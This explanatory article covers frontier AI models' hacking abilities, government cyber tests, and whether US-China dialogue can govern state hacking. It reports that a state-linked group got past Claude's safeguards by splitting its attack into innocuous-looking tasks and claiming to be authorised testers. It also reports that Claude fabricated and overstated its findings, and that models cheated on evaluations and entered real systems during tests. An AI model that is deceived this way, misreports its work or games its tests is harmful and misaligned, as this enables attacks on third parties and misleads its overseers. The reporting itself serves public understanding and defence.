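# Frontier AI, state hacking and whether dialogue between countries can govern it

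## What is the dispute about AI, hacking and dialogue between countries?

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can find software flaws that nobody had noticed and write code to exploit them. This makes them dual use, since a company can use a model to repair its own programs and an intelligence service can use the same model to break into someone else's. States were hacking one another long before these models existed. During 2026, governments, AI companies and chip makers have argued over how to respond, and in particular over whether rivals such as the United States and China can keep the technology in check by talking to each other.

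On 15 April 2026, in *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. Patel said that, according to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, one of them 27 years old. He asked whether it would threaten American companies and national security if Chinese companies and the Chinese government had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies of it.

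Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a kind that China has in abundance, and that China also has plenty of energy and half the world's AI researchers. He argued that making China an enemy was therefore a poor way to make the world safe. American and Chinese researchers should talk, he said, and the two countries should "try to both agree on what not to use the AI for". He was delighted that AI could find bugs, which he said it is supposed to do. Patel later asked how a model that could exploit unknown flaws in all American software was not a weapon. Huang replied that the solution was "dialogues with the researchers and dialogues with China, and dialogues with all the countries". In the same answer he said that the United States must stay ahead in computing, so he was not offering dialogue as a replacement for competition. He has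 since repeated his position. *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026) reported an October interview in which he told Bloomberg that anyone who cares about AI safety must "open dialogues" with China.

### Three claims in one conversation

The exchange runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Huang claims that dialogue can keep states from misusing AI. Whether he is right depends on how governments behave after making promises, and has little to do with chips.

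On supply, he claimed that China already has enough computing power for the attacks Patel fears, saying "they've already reached that threshold and beyond". Patel did not think there was a threshold. He granted that China could eventually train a model like Mythos, but he worried about when, and how many copies it could run, because the country that has such a model first can repair its software before the other side has one, and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. So the two were partly answering different questions. The claim about supply also doesn't support the claim about diplomacy. If China has all the chips it needs, withholding chips achieves little and talking is one of the few things left to try, but that is no reason to expect talking to work.

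Critics say technologists like Huang misjudge the security consequences of what they sell. *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, called his answer "willfully naïve". Even if the critics are right in general, Huang could be right about China. He also has a stake in the matter. The Star's *Nvidia's Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue* reports that he had spent the previous year pressing the Trump administration to relax the export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, while the chief executive of Anthropic, in which Nvidia is investing $10 billion, wanted the controls tightened. Huang told Patel that the controls sacrifice a whole market "for the benefit of one company". Both firms argue for the policy that suits them, which is a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them.

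Huang has since partly conceded to his critics, writing in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Two days earlier, a senior House Republican had accused him of "willful blindness" on national security, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). But Huang's admission concerned how China might get restricted chips, not hacking, and he did not take back what he had told Patel.

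### How a break-in works

Here, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. Official definitions are often wider. Several in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, cover weak procedures as well as bad code. *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also includes mistakes by users and useful features that attackers misuse.

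Suppose a town's water company lets its engineers log in from home through a program it bought from a software firm. An engineer who forgets a password types in a user name and an email address, and the program sends a new password to that address. The programmer meant to add a check that the address belongs to the engineer, but forgot. The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is the method of taking advantage of it, in which an attacker enters an engineer's user name with the attacker's own email address and receives a new password. As long as the software firm doesn't know the check is missing, the flaw is a zero-day, and no repair exists because the firm doesn't know one is needed.

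Once the firm finds out, it issues a repair, called a patch. The flaw then stops being a zero-day, but attackers can still use it against customers who have not installed the patch. The NCSC observed that methods built for one attack can become common tools within days of their discovery, and New Zealand's cyber security centre, NCSC-NZ, reports that attackers still succeed with flaws up to two years after their disclosure. This limits Patel's argument for a head start, because time to repair software helps only those who use that time.

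The NCSC divides an intrusion into four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect". In the survey, the intruder reads the water company's job advertisements and its staff's online profiles to work out which login program it uses and how it forms user names. Delivery means getting into a position to use the flaw. This is easy here because the login page is open to the internet, but in other cases it may take an email with a malicious attachment or an infected USB stick. The breach happens when the intruder obtains the password and logs in. In the "affect" stage, the intruder carries out their aim, usually after exploring quietly and taking over an administrator's account. An intruder with a stolen or guessed password can get just as far without a software flaw, so a model's ability to find flaws is only a partial measure of its ability to hack.

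### What the intruder came for

Through the first three stages a spy, a saboteur and a thief do the same things. They part company only at the end.

An intruder who reads a water company's correspondence with the government is committing espionage. If the intruder copies the design of a new filter and gives it to a manufacturer at home, that is economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a country's companies. An intruder may also take nothing, keep the password, and check every few months that it still works, so as to be able to stop the pumps in a war. This is called pre-positioning. Stopping the pumps is sabotage, and locking the billing records and demanding money is crime.

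There are real cases of each, and American officials think they have found pre-positioning on a large scale. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, from the US cyber security agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, describes a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, that had access to the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organisations, in some cases for at least five years. The agencies inferred that the group was pre-positioning because the targets made little sense for spying and because, after stealing passwords, the intruders did almost nothing except occasionally steal the current ones again. TSA (2024), a statement from the US transport security agency, describes a shift in Chinese activity from espionage towards preparation for disruptive attacks. As of May 2026 these intrusions had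 caused no outages, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

On 29 December 2025, attackers used data-wiping software against Poland's energy sector, including a combined heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. Poland's national incident response team, CERT Polska, calls it the first purely destructive cyberattack on the country's energy sector in its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

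Governments value some of these activities far more than the rest, so they will bargain over some and refuse to discuss others. They will not give up spying on other governments. A state that stopped would lose sight of its rivals' plans and have no good way to check whether they had stopped too. On the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump told reporters, "We spy like hell on them too," according to Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026). CSIS reports that his administration had also shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against telephone companies that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials feared the sanctions would endanger a trade deal.

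Economic espionage is easier to give up. A country whose companies own many valuable secrets gains more from a ban than it loses, and the United States and China agreed to one in 2015. Countries also lose fairly little by renouncing sabotage in peacetime, since the victim notices and may retaliate. Pre-positioning is harder to ban, because armed forces want the option for wartime, when peacetime promises lapse, and because a spy's access to a network looks much like a saboteur's until somebody uses it. Most governments already treat hacking for money as a crime, but there is at least one large exception. The US intelligence chief, Gabbard (2026), said in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* that North Korea probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, which helps pay for its weapons.

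Any bargain of this kind also depends on establishing who carried out an operation. This is difficult because attackers work through other people's machines, and CSIS notes a recent warning from Western agencies that Chinese groups now route their operations through large networks of hijacked household devices. Investigators look for habits and equipment that match earlier cases. In Poland, CERT Polska (2026) compared the servers, routers and traffic patterns behind the attack with those of a known group, variously called Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Ghost Blizzard, and found a high degree of overlap. The Hacker News (2026) reports that analysts link this group to Russia's Federal Security Service, but that the security companies ESET and Dragos, with moderate confidence, blamed a different Russian state group, Sandworm. The investigators still agreed that Russia was responsible, which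 may be enough for a diplomatic protest but does not settle matters with a government that denies everything, as Chinese officials routinely do. Leaders also do not always back their own agencies. When a reporter asked Trump about Chinese intruders in critical infrastructure, he answered, "Well, you don't know that," and then conceded that it was very possible.

### States and everyone else

Patel asked about the Chinese government. Huang answered that dialogue would make sure "people" do not use the technology in that way, but "people" covers two different problems.

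Criminals and terrorists who get hold of a powerful AI model are a danger to every government. China and the United States both want to stop a gang that can lock a hospital's files, and neither gives up anything it wants by doing so. When states use powerful models against each other, however, they do so deliberately because they consider it useful. Each state gains by harming the other, so an agreement has to offer both sides something worth more than the hacking they give up.

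Diplomats have so far focused on a problem that the US and China share. TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026) reported that during the Beijing summit in May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, recommends a similar approach, with a narrow conversation about extreme risks and the kinds of misuse that neither government can contain alone. It considers a grand bargain over AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

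Even the shared problem is complicated. North Korea's thefts are crimes committed by a state. Criminals can also get a capable model by downloading an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can run and alter and which its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw. Huang told Patel that security researchers need open models, that many of them come from China, and that America "ought to not suffocate that". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), two policy analysts who favour talks, would keep open-source policy, export controls and access to American models off the agenda, as they explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That probably makes the talks easier to hold, but it also excludes one of the main ways a dangerous capability could reach the people both governments want to stop.

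### What "govern" could mean

Agreeing on what not to use AI for, as Huang puts it, would mean banning particular uses. Two governments might promise, for instance, never to let a model break into foreign networks without a human decision at each step. Such a ban is the most ambitious thing "govern" could mean, and the hardest to check, because victims see the intrusion but seldom the tool used.

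Governments could instead limit targets, putting hospitals or power grids off limits whatever tools an attacker uses. Damage to a power grid is at least visible, so the victim would know that somebody had broken the rule, but would still have to work out who. Such a rule is harder to apply to pre-positioning, because the intruder has entered a forbidden system but not yet harmed it.

A government can also try to slow the spread of a capability without the other side's consent. American limits on chip exports work this way, as did Anthropic's decision to release Mythos only to selected companies and officials. CSIS says the chip limits hold back China's ability to train the most advanced models, but it measures the American lead in months, so delay gains little more than time. Huang and Patel disagreed mostly about whether it gains even that. Countries can also work together to slow the spread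 when the aim is to keep models from criminals, as in Bessent's protocol.

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of technical practice, which is more modest than any of these. The countries would not negotiate an agreement, so there would be none to violate. The exchange might make both countries' systems safer, but it would not restrain either side's own hackers.

Finally, governments can use a working line of communication to manage a crisis. Before anyone retaliates, one government can ask whether the other was behind an attack, or warn that an operation has spread further than intended. This doesn't prevent hacking, but it can help a good deal when the facts emerge slowly. CERT Polska published its first findings about a month after the December attack, and the public didn't learn until August that the attackers had also hit a second heat and power plant.

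## What can frontier models do in an attacker's hands, and in a defender's?

Huang said that AI is supposed to find bugs, and this is the same skill that alarmed Patel. A developer does not have to teach a model hacking separately. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its skill at reasoning and at "agentic" coding, in which a model works through a long task by itself, running programs and reacting to the results.

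To notice the missing check in the water company's login program, a programmer has to work out what the author wanted the code to do and what it actually does, then spot the difference. The programmer will also want to prove that the flaw is real by giving the program an input that triggers it. These steps are the same whether the programmer wants to repair the program or rob its users. A defender then writes the missing check, while an attacker sends the input to somebody else's server.

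Attackers often have to do more than that, because many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the machine takes further skill. Mythos Preview has that skill. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic's testers were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then join the blocks into a complete one. Defenders need some of this skill too, because a software firm with a thousand flaws to repair wants to know which ones an intruder could use, and the surest way to find out is to try exploiting them.

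A company that sells a model often can't tell from a request whether it is helping an attacker or a defender, so if it blocks suspicious requests, it blocks defenders too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates by August 2026, when OpenAI gave those it had vetted a less restricted version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Everyone else gets stricter treatment. OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that try to trick a model into hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

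This rules out the simplest agreement governments could have made, a ban on training models to hack. Such a ban would achieve little if the ability comes from training models to program, which no government wants to stop.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic published its findings about Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, eight days before Huang's interview appeared. In only a few weeks, and with almost no human steering, the model had found the thousands of flaws that Patel cited, all of them zero-days and many of them critical. The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a program that handles video inside many other products, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting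 the flaw. Such tools mostly throw inputs at a program and wait for it to fail, whereas a model can read the line and work out what assumptions it depends on. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control.

The makers of all three programs have since issued patches. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew in April without revealing the details beforehand.

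Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, could already find flaws. According to Old Dominion University (2026), which summarises Anthropic's assessment, Mythos Preview also builds exploits and runs them. Cheng and colleagues call this a "step-change" and one of the main reasons for not releasing the model generally. Anthropic's own comparison shows a substantial gap between the two models on CyberGym, a benchmark of security tasks. The improvement also extended beyond security. In the model's technical document, Anthropic describes a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks, as one would expect if hacking skill grows out of general skill.

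Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to get the model to defenders first. It began with twelve organisations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and Huang's own company, Nvidia. More than 40 others that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. The partners search their own products for flaws and fix them, ideally before anyone hostile has a comparable model. This puts Patel's head start into practice. In October Anthropic widened the arrangement, and security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access with fewer automatic blocks.

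The head start is not shared equally. All twelve founding members are American, and Anthropic argues in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI. Access was uneven even within the American government. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) had Mythos Preview but CISA did not. The NSA protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, while CISA's job is protection. An outsider, and certainly a Chinese official, could reasonably doubt that the project was purely defensive.

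Whether AI-assisted defence works depends on repairing flaws, which is harder to speed up than finding them. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for AI systems that do both. The seven finalists' systems found 54 of the 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 of those, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. In the previous year's round, the teams found only 37%. A fix cost about $152, and models have improved a great deal since. But the systems left eleven of the flaws they found unpatched, and an attacker may need only one.

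Defenders have one advantage in that they can search their own code for flaws before they release it, and any they remove then never need a patch. The models may therefore favour attackers while old software stays in use and defenders after that, though nobody knows how long the first period will last. Anthropic expects defensive work to take perhaps years, and the models to improve substantially within months.

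### What the British tests found

Anthropic was describing its own product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides an outside measure. It has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and because it repeats its tests, it can also estimate how fast those skills are growing.

AISI's basic test is a set of 96 self-contained puzzles, which it calls narrow tasks. A model might have to find the weakness in a website, or work out what a program does without seeing its source code. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks, at four levels of difficulty, for comparisons over time. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could typically solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for an expert with more than ten years in the field.

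To measure the trend, the institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The institute does not know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

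The numbers are rough because the institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Just six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the tasks can no longer show the limit of its skill. The earlier trend is more reliable, since leaving out any single model only moves the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, gets 4.2 months over about the same period. Models are improving at hacking and programming at roughly the same speed, which again fits the idea that the two are largely one skill.

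Breaking into a network takes more than solving puzzles, because the attacker must complete many steps in the right order. To test this ability, the institute uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that can be attacked safely. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computers that run pumps and valves. The designers planted a chain of weaknesses in both ranges for the attacker to find.

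"Zero Energy", the hardest range, has no planted route. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research, and has protections that many real firms lack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and that NCSC helped review the design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the work took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models released that year had solved it.

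| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models' goal was to take control of the research zone, and they received no hints about how to do it. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

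Patel worried about how many copies of a dangerous model China could run, which depends on its supply of chips. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts on networks like this one would cost about $168,000, which any intelligence service can afford. The price could be higher if chips were scarce, and real targets would take more work, but for a campaign of that size, getting hold of the model looks like a bigger obstacle than paying to run it.

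### What a simulated network leaves out

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders, shut down accounts or cut off infected computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or as evidence that it could evade a capable security team.

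This gap matters more for states than for thieves. A criminal who locks a hospital's files can be discovered once the job is done, but a spy or a government pre-positioning itself in a power grid has to stay hidden for months or years, and the ranges don't test that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, offers a hint of how well models can hide. On its shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection barely changed, at 52% against 51% for the older model. In the same evaluation, the model made no successful attacks against fully hardened targets, although it could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of others.

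Active defence can probably cut an attacker's success substantially. Alias Robotics tested its own commercial product and reports in *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time once the automated defender began closing ports and changing rules during the attack. That range is so wide that the result must depend heavily on the network.

Other features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. OpenAI's safeguards were off, as was one of the standard Windows protections, and the software lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute will test starting positions both outside and inside the network in the next version.

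Zero Energy also left out things that would have helped an attacker, such as employees to deceive and the forgotten old machines that give intruders a way into real networks. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that NCSC commonly sees. Help Net Security adds that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is probably more relevant to state hacking for now.

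### Is it the model or its tools?

A model on its own only produces text, so to attack a network it needs a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it run commands, keeps its notes and prompts it to try again after a failure. Some critics argue that the model gets credit in tests for what the scaffold does. Alias Robotics calls the attention to Mythos a "fallacy" and attributes much of the recent progress to its own open-source scaffold. It has a product to promote, but the DARPA contest gives the argument some support, because the finalists built elaborate systems around models far weaker than today's and found 77% of the planted flaws.

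If the critics are right, withholding the best model delays attackers less than it seems to, because a patient attacker can partly make up for a weaker model with better tools. A rule based only on a model's abilities would also miss part of the danger.

The tests don't support the strong version of the argument, though. On its narrow tasks, AISI deliberately uses a simple scaffold and stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It says both choices lower the scores, so clever tools did not cause the rise in scores on those tasks. On The Last Ones, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and still thinks larger budgets would help, particularly for the newest models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt while the Astra models always succeeded, a difference far more likely to come from the models than from anything around them.

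Flaws in the tests themselves are better reasons to distrust a score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the small technology firm noze. Models may do better on old flaws because descriptions of them are in the training data. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that takes a short cut can look more skilled than it is. The institute ran Zero Energy with the internet off, a sensible precaution because other models had entered real systems during tests.

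OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is stricter than any of these benchmarks. A model reaches it if it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model met this threshold. Zero Energy resembles the second condition, except that the network was simulated and had no one defending it.

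### How long the head start lasts

Safeguards and vetted access work only while the developer controls the model. Developers lose that control when they release a model's weights, so the head start that Project Glasswing gives defenders will end, at the latest, when an open-weight model matches the one those defenders use.

The institute measures that delay by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the ranges it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. These two results give the published gap of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even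 when it came out. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has so few of them. Through most of 2025, its internal tests showed a gap of six to ten months.

If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, open models that lag by four to seven months can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. That gap is real, but not large enough to be reassuring. The open models are also cheaper. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards hardly hindered the testers.

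The institute made this estimate before any open model had matched Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and it warns that open models may not make the same jumps on the same schedule. The estimate also covers only published models. A Chinese company could have a better model in-house, and the Chinese government might have access to it, so the gap is a poor measure of how far behind China itself is.

The best available check was an assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. AISI tested it in July 2026 with CAISI, the AI testing institute in the US Commerce Department, and reported that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. The two allied governments were able to test a Chinese model without negotiating with Beijing. That will be much harder with any model a government keeps secret. In December, Haigh cited a lag of four to six months and said that open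 models would probably match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

This evidence is awkward for both Huang and his critics. The critics want to deny China the chips to build such a model, but if the gap holds, Chinese companies will be giving one away within about a year. Huang wants dialogue and also wants open models to flourish, but even if governments reach an agreement, they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

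### Weaknesses in encryption

Defenders cannot always fix a flaw by patching one product. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) they name no algorithms and withhold their methods. They say they see no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

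They told the US government first. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The NSA called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The US also briefed the UK, and the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

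There is a good case for disclosing it in this order. Thousands of firms may use the same algorithm in their products and need time to replace it, and publishing the method would have helped whoever was quickest to misuse it. But the NSA also reads other countries' communications. A government that hears of such a weakness early can protect its own networks, read foreign traffic while others still rely on the old algorithms, or do both, and nobody outside can tell which. Americans would be just as suspicious if a Chinese company had made the discovery and told Beijing.

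On the day of the announcement, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told a conference in Doha that "no nation can make this exponential tech safe alone". In this case, at least, other countries can protect themselves without waiting for an agreement, because the post-quantum standards are public and any bank or ministry can adopt them.

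## How are states already using AI in cyber operations?

Almost seven months before Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, hackers were spying with Claude Code, an ordinary Anthropic product that lets Claude write and run programs for its user. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the operation. Anthropic noticed it in mid-September 2025 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group behind it, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

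### The GTG-1002 campaign

The hackers built a scaffold around Claude Code. When an operator entered a target, the scaffold split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job on its own looked like routine technical work. The operators also told Claude, as an honest tester would, that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences.

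Claude then looked for weak points, wrote exploits, tried the passwords it collected and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours getting from a first scan to a foothold inside the network, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the attack. Stealing a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and what data to take.

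Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace of the requests, which at times reached several per second, far faster than a person could type. The figure covers running the attacks and presumably leaves out the work of building the scaffold. It also describes Claude's share of the work, not its share of the skill. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then, because OpenAI's Astra models took over AISI's hardest range with nobody checking their work.

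The hackers got into up to four of the 30 organisations, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, in Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. The company said the US government was not among those breached. That is a low success rate, but a spy who spends a few minutes on each target can tolerate many failures.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence", but Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted that independent agencies had not confirmed this. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised Anthropic for publishing but asked how it had discovered the attack, how it had identified the group as Chinese-backed, and which agencies and companies the hackers had targeted. Klein's team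 pointed to the group's digital infrastructure and other clues, but Anthropic's report lists no server addresses or other traces that other investigators could check against their own records. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

Observers also disagreed about how new this was. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available tools, and Anthropic says the hackers' own programming went into connecting those tools to Claude. *The Large-Scale AI-Powered Cyberattack*, an assessment by the security company CYFIRMA, finds merit in describing the campaign both as a new class of threat and as an amplified version of an old one. It identifies the real changes as greater speed, more simultaneous attacks and less need for people. Earlier that summer, another security firm, Volexity, had caught Chinese-backed hackers using language models as assistants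 to choose targets, draft deceptive emails and write malicious software. GTG-1002 went further and had AI do most of the work.

### An attack tool anyone can copy

Anthropic could stop the hackers from using its models by closing their accounts. By mid-2026 this mattered less, because attackers had a tool that did not depend on any one company's model.

In July 2026 a Chinese engineer using the name Autumn-27 published Artex, an AI framework for penetration testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub. In penetration testing, a company pays people to break into its systems and report how they did it. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), the operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. The engineer took the code down on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then other users had copied it more than 12,000 times,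 according to research by the software company Datadog cited in Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, later claimed ownership of Artex and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

Artex has no model of its own and works with nearly any model its user chooses, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The FBI examined copies of Artex that attackers were running and found that they most often used Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's cheap Flash models. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the bureau attributed this to the models' ability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing. Attackers could have tried to trick stronger American models into helping,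 but most used the cheaper Chinese models instead.

The kind of hacking states do today runs on cheap models, which weakens the case that chip controls can stop it. Some attackers do not pay for the computing at all. Amazon recorded Artex agents stealing the keys that customers use to pay for AI services, then using those keys to run the agents that looked for more. Amazon linked this activity to several Chinese groups, with only moderate confidence. But Patel was worried about a far more capable model, and Artex is not evidence of how many copies of such a model China could run.

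An early case of AI agents attacking a government occurred in Taiwan. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. In about four days, AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable sells security products and has an interest in the threat looking large, but the ministry confirmed the attack. These figures don't show who was behind it.

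### The ConnectWise break-in

The best-documented Artex case involves Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state and that has been active since 2021. Microsoft attributed the October break-in at ConnectWise to the group. ConnectWise sells software that IT contractors use to manage their clients' systems, so an intruder who gets into ConnectWise can reach its customers too. Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that the group had breached organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other industries since September. Most of its attempts failed, but in several cases it went from choosing a target to holding a privileged account in less than three hours.

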